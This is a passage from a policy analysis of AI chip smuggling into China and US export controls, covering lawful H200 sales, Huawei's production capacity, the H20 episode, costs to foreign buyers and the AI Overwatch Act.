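Undeclared chips would undermine this accounting. Another 10,000 H100s in an unknown building could exceed the limit in a month, and that is only about 1.5% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. China would also have to declare chips that reached it in violation of American law. Their owners would have little reason to report them unless the United States promised not to use the declaration against them, and Congress might well call that an amnesty for smugglers.

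Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks developed for export controls could later help monitor AI agreements. Experience with cameras, location signals and random returns would be useful. But a company in Malaysia accepts American checks because it wants more American chips, whereas China would want equal rights to inspect data centers in Virginia.

### Whether agreements could be the main remedy

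One reason to make agreements the main remedy is that most diversion happens abroad, where American officials need another government's help. This reason is strong for resales but weaker for first sales, which in the largest alleged schemes involved established sellers that American law already covers.

The case for agreements also depends on foreign governments being able to find out what Americans cannot. They control customs, company registries and the police, and can ask an electricity company about a building. But they do not always use these powers, as Malaysia's lack of import records shows. Agreements would have to come with information and perhaps money for training, or governments would be committing to checks they cannot make.

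Supporters of an agreement must also assume that enough governments would take part. Smugglers need only one convenient country, so they can move when another tightens its rules. C4ADS traced some shipments through Vietnam and India, neither of which is among the five countries in the November rule. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), but smugglers may move on before he does. An agreement that left out a few countries would still be worth having, since each change of route takes smugglers time and exposes them to new partners who may inform on them.

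Sovereignty limits cooperation between states but does not prevent it. Singapore refuses to enforce American export controls but prosecutes people who lie to server builders, and Malaysia wrote its own permit rule. Governments seem more willing to pass their own laws and invite American officials to particular inspections than to give them a general right of entry. This arrangement can work for BIS if the host government lets inspectors in quickly.

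Differing interests are a more serious problem. Data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to the newspaper's *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysia can oppose smuggling and still want those customers. An agreement limited to smuggled chips is therefore more likely to succeed than one that also asks Malaysia to turn away Chinese tenants. If the United States insists on turning them away, it may get less help stopping smuggling.

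Delay is mainly a problem for treaties. Wassenaar members would need Russia's consent, and negotiating an AI treaty with China might take years, during which chipmakers would release several new generations of chips. Narrower cooperation can start much sooner. Washington could give Malaysia the list of importers this month, and BIS and Singapore's police could tell each other when they open a case on the same company. Either step would help even without a signed agreement, although a written arrangement would make it harder for a new minister or a busy prosecutor to stop sharing.

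## How legal sales and Chinese-made chips change what prevention is worth

Cameras, audits, licenses and extra agents all cost money, and what they achieve depends on what a Chinese buyer does when a smuggled chip fails to arrive. If the buyer can order the same chip lawfully the next day, the police have stopped a crime but withheld almost no computing power. For a single buyer,

computing power withheld = power of the chips stopped − power of the chips that replace them

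The replacement might be an H200, which the United States has let Nvidia sell to some Chinese companies, or Huawei's Ascend 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The table uses that figure for the 910C and peak speeds for Nvidia's chips, and assumes that the buyer replaces each lost chip with a single substitute.

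| 1,000 chips stopped | Replacement | H100-equivalents withheld |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | None | 2,270 |
| B200 | Ascend 910C | 1,670 |
| B200 | Lawful H200 | 1,270 |
| H200 | Ascend 910C | 400 |
| H200 | Lawful H200 | 0 |

The calculation is different for China as a whole. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a buyer who turns to Huawei gets chips that another Chinese company would have bought, so the country still loses the full 2,270 H100-equivalents. A replacement makes up for China's loss of a smuggled chip only if it leads to extra imports or production.

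### Lawful sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. BIS followed on January 15, 2026, replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's performance. BIS set several conditions:

- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
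- The computing power of that product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- No military or weapons user may receive the chips or use them remotely.

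The government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore goes to the United States before it goes to Shanghai.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in most countries outside China. So Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s for Hangzhou than for Kuala Lumpur, where American officials could inspect the chips more easily.

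The volume cap is high. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the cap could permit between 787,000 and one million H200s. A million would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as the chips China could manufacture in 2026.

The condition on American supply could be much stricter than the cap if BIS enforced it. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock would leave American customers short, but strong evidence that making new H200s would. The H200 and the B200 use the same kind of memory, which was scarce, and the memory in 100,000 H200s could supply 75,000 B200s. In computing power,

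(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) ≈ 1.7

so American customers would lose 1.7 times as much as China gained.

The Chinese government has limited the trade more than the American cap has. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. In July 2026 *The Information* reported that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors and keep the H200s for training.

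On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products, including the H200, to China. She gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

Sales of those products to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. That would cover at most about 89,000 H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sold.

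If Beijing let in all 600,000 chips, China would gain nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought there by the end of 2025. Policing in Malaysia could not offset that gain. For now, though, few Chinese companies can count on buying H200s legally instead of buying smuggled ones.

Chinese companies can more easily buy weaker chips. CNA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards might replace smuggled chips for answering users' questions, but they would be a worse substitute for training a large model.

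### What happened when the United States restricted the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the 2023 export rules. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export it, which in effect banned its sale to China until July. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during those months. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, and argues that the restriction increased the incentive to smuggle.

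The amounts are at least consistent with that. Chinese companies had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the ban. If those imports took about 13 months, the ban withheld the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s in three months, slightly more than smugglers reportedly brought in.

But nobody knows how much smugglers would have brought in if H20s had been on sale. The most popular smuggled chip that spring was the B200, which had only recently become available and is many times as powerful as an H20, so some buyers would have wanted it anyway. Smugglers also had a reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance deadline fell in May.

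Demand on the gray market appeared to fall when the United States lifted its H20 restriction in July, which is more direct evidence for the link. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI does not know whether smuggling recovered. The episode makes it likely that banning a chip that was legal to sell sends some buyers to smugglers, but it cannot show how many.

### How much Huawei can make

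The published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of two, or four if they include McGuire's deliberately generous scenario:

| Estimate for 2025 | AI chips |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all of China) | 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 200,000–300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 |

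Analysts disagree partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would lack the high-bandwidth memory to turn most of them into working chips. TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, before it learned that they were for Huawei. Some of Huawei's 2025 chips may contain those dies, so Huawei's output may overstate what Chinese factories can do.

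If each chip has 60% of the computing power of an H100, 400,000 chips equal 240,000 H100s, and the high case equals 480,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is also 480,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers may therefore have supplied twice as much computing power as Huawei that year, or about the same amount if Huawei made far more chips than anyone had reported. The smuggling estimate is uncertain enough that Huawei could have supplied more than smugglers did.

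The quality of Chinese-made chips may not improve quickly. McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's new chips for 2026 have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than its 910C, and the company planned nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of 2027. SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese foundry, cannot get the machines it needs for more advanced production.

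Forecasts for 2026 differ too. McGuire's median case assumes a million Huawei chips, equal to somewhat under 600,000 H100-equivalents. IFP's comparison with the H200 implies about 250,000 H100-equivalents for all of China. McGuire wants to keep the controls, but he chose high figures for Huawei to avoid exaggerating its weakness. Both forecasts predate most of 2026, and a breakthrough in Chinese memory production would make them out of date.

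### Does strict prevention help China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang has long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Nvidia and AMD told officials much the same in September 2026, according to a *Politico* story summarized in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The argument needs four premises:

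1. Chinese companies that cannot get American chips buy Chinese ones.
2. Those purchases help Huawei and its suppliers make more and better chips than they otherwise would.
3. If the United States allowed sales, China would rely on American chips and develop its own more slowly.
4. American companies would earn substantial revenue that they now lose.

The first premise is true of some purchases, but companies can buy only the chips Huawei has available. Gray market prices suggest that many buyers would rather pay a high price for an Nvidia chip than wait. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier.

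Huawei's immediate problem seems to be a lack of memory and manufacturing equipment, which more orders from Alibaba cannot fix. Over ten years, though, those orders could matter a good deal, because they help pay for research and because engineers who have to use Huawei's chips write software for them and find their faults.

Officials in both capitals seem to have believed the third premise. Some in Washington reportedly thought that H200 sales could slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes similar concerns in Beijing about China's domestic progress, and a proposal to make companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200. Because Beijing took the danger seriously, it rationed the imports, so allowing sales did not make China dependent. McGuire suspects that China's earlier refusal of H20s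 was a bargaining tactic, but the H200s in Hong Kong suggest a more lasting policy.

The fourth premise depends on how long the chip shortage lasts. China once provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. The same share of its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion would be $23 billion to $29 billion. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts its actual sales there, of licensed Hopper products, at about 2% of revenue. But Nvidia cannot make enough chips for its other customers, so for now it can sell them most of what China would have bought. If demand elsewhere weakens, Nvidia will lose revenue by not selling more to China.

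The argument supports lawful sales better than it supports tolerating smuggling. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that H200 sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. Smuggled chips are sold without those conditions. A government that accepts all four premises should license more chips, so that it collects the tariff and gets a list of users, rather than let Malaysian shell companies decide who gets the chips.

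### Does each diverted chip matter?

Supporters of strict prevention assume that China wants far more computing power than it has, and the evidence for this is good. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The high prices also suggest strong demand, though stricter enforcement may have also contributed to them.

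They must also show that neither Huawei nor lawful imports can fill the gap. If the published estimates are roughly right, Huawei cannot fill it soon. Lawful imports could fill much of it, but only if both governments and Nvidia agreed, and in late 2026 none of the three seemed eager. The premise is therefore true for now, but that could easily change.

Another premise is that a buyer who loses a shipment won't replace it. The buyer may instead order from another smuggler, in which case the police have only caused a delay. High prices make this more likely. A trader who buys a server for $268,000 and sells it for $900,000 gains $632,000 before expenses, so the maximum civil fine of $536,000 would not by itself make the sale unprofitable, even if BIS were certain to impose it. If the police catch only a few smugglers, they may mainly raise the profits of the others.

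The last premise, that computing power makes a dangerous difference, holds for some chips more than others. The Indian Express mentions research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Such chips evidently help Chinese developers compete, though the patterns cannot show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. Fifty smuggled H100s that run a shop's product recommendations add little to anyone's military strength unless they free other chips for more dangerous work.

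On the present figures, this second argument is stronger, but "each diverted chip matters" is an overstatement. Stopping a thousand B200s bound for a leading developer deprives it of a good deal of computing power that it cannot easily replace. If Nvidia resumed H200 sales, stopping a thousand H200s would deprive a buyer with an approved import quota of almost nothing. Investigators with limited time should therefore prioritize large shipments of Blackwell and newer chips.

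### Costs to lawful buyers in other countries

Most buyers in Malaysia or Brazil have nothing to do with smuggling, yet they bear part of the burden of preventing it. BIS estimates that its standard license application takes only 29.7 minutes. That is plausible for filling in the form, but a data center with several hundred tenants will need much longer to find out who owns each one.

Delay can cost more than paperwork. The November licenses are too new for reliable figures on waiting times, but rental prices give an idea of the stakes. IFP found that an H200 rented for about $4 an hour at the end of 2025. If a data center waits 60 days for 1,000 of them, it forgoes up to

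1,000 × 24 × 60 × $4 = $5.76 million

or nearly a fifth of what the chips would cost at $30,000 each. A small company may feel this more than Microsoft, which has other data centers to serve its customers in the meantime.

Buyers may also come to distrust American suppliers. Within a year the United States restricted the H20, allowed it again and then approved the H200, so a company planning a data center in Penang cannot know what the rules will be when it needs replacements. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Kress expected other customers to buy the supply, so total revenue would not suffer. But in the long term Nvidia could lose potential customers in Southeast Asia.

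For now these customers have few alternatives. McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data center outside China owned and run by a Chinese company, and Huawei cannot meet demand within China. Customers' distrust would cost American suppliers more once Huawei had enough chips to sell abroad.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The Commerce Department can now allow or block sales of advanced chips without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. It can therefore legalize sales of a chip that investigators spent the previous year tracking down. Each version of the AI Overwatch Act would limit that discretion in a different way.

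Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House in December 2025. He modeled it on Congress's review of arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), and it covered chips at least as capable as the H20. Congress would have 30 days to review a proposed sale and could block it by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The president can veto such a resolution, so blocking a sale would usually require a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

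The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced with four other senators in April, would require BIS to send Congress each proposed license at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would have to certify that the sale would not help China's military, reduce the supply of chips to Americans or harm the American lead in total computing power. The bill has no resolution process for blocking a sale, so Congress could stop one only by passing a law or pressuring the administration.

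The April bill would also end all existing licenses. BIS would then have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary sends Congress a national AI strategy, and the bill sets no deadline for sending it. The strategy would have to assess whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, which is the main factual dispute between the two arguments.

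BIS would have to deny every license for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and for any data center chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 and exceeded the ordinary control thresholds. So Nvidia could not avoid the ban by designing a new chip for China with a TPP just below 21,000.

Under the bill, chips bound for most countries would need no license if a "trusted" American company kept control of them. To qualify, a company would have to keep most of its controlled computing power in the United States, pass annual checks and have no more than 10% Chinese or other restricted ownership. This would spare large American cloud companies much of the paperwork, but their local competitors in Malaysia would still have to apply for licenses.

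Senators added a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act to their defense bill in July. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and a certification to Congress before BIS licenses less advanced ones. An earlier version had a two-year ban, according to a press report that Banks's office reposted as *Tech* (2026). The White House later added terms on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad without endorsing the measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that the version cleared for the final defense bill in December keeps the 18-month ban and includes terms on remote access.

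Critics object that the act takes a foreign policy decision away from the president. The activist Laura Loomer argued that a Democratic House could use it to "greenlight" sales to China, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying. A better reply to Loomer is that Congress could delay or block a license but could not grant one. The objection about presidential control is stronger, because a president negotiating with China might want to offer chips quickly in return for rare earths.

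The act would make the value of prevention more predictable, because for 18 months buyers could not legally get a Blackwell chip to replace one that investigators had stopped. But if the act also reduced H200 sales, it could send more buyers to smugglers, as the H20 restriction probably did, and BIS would need enough staff to deal with the added smuggling.
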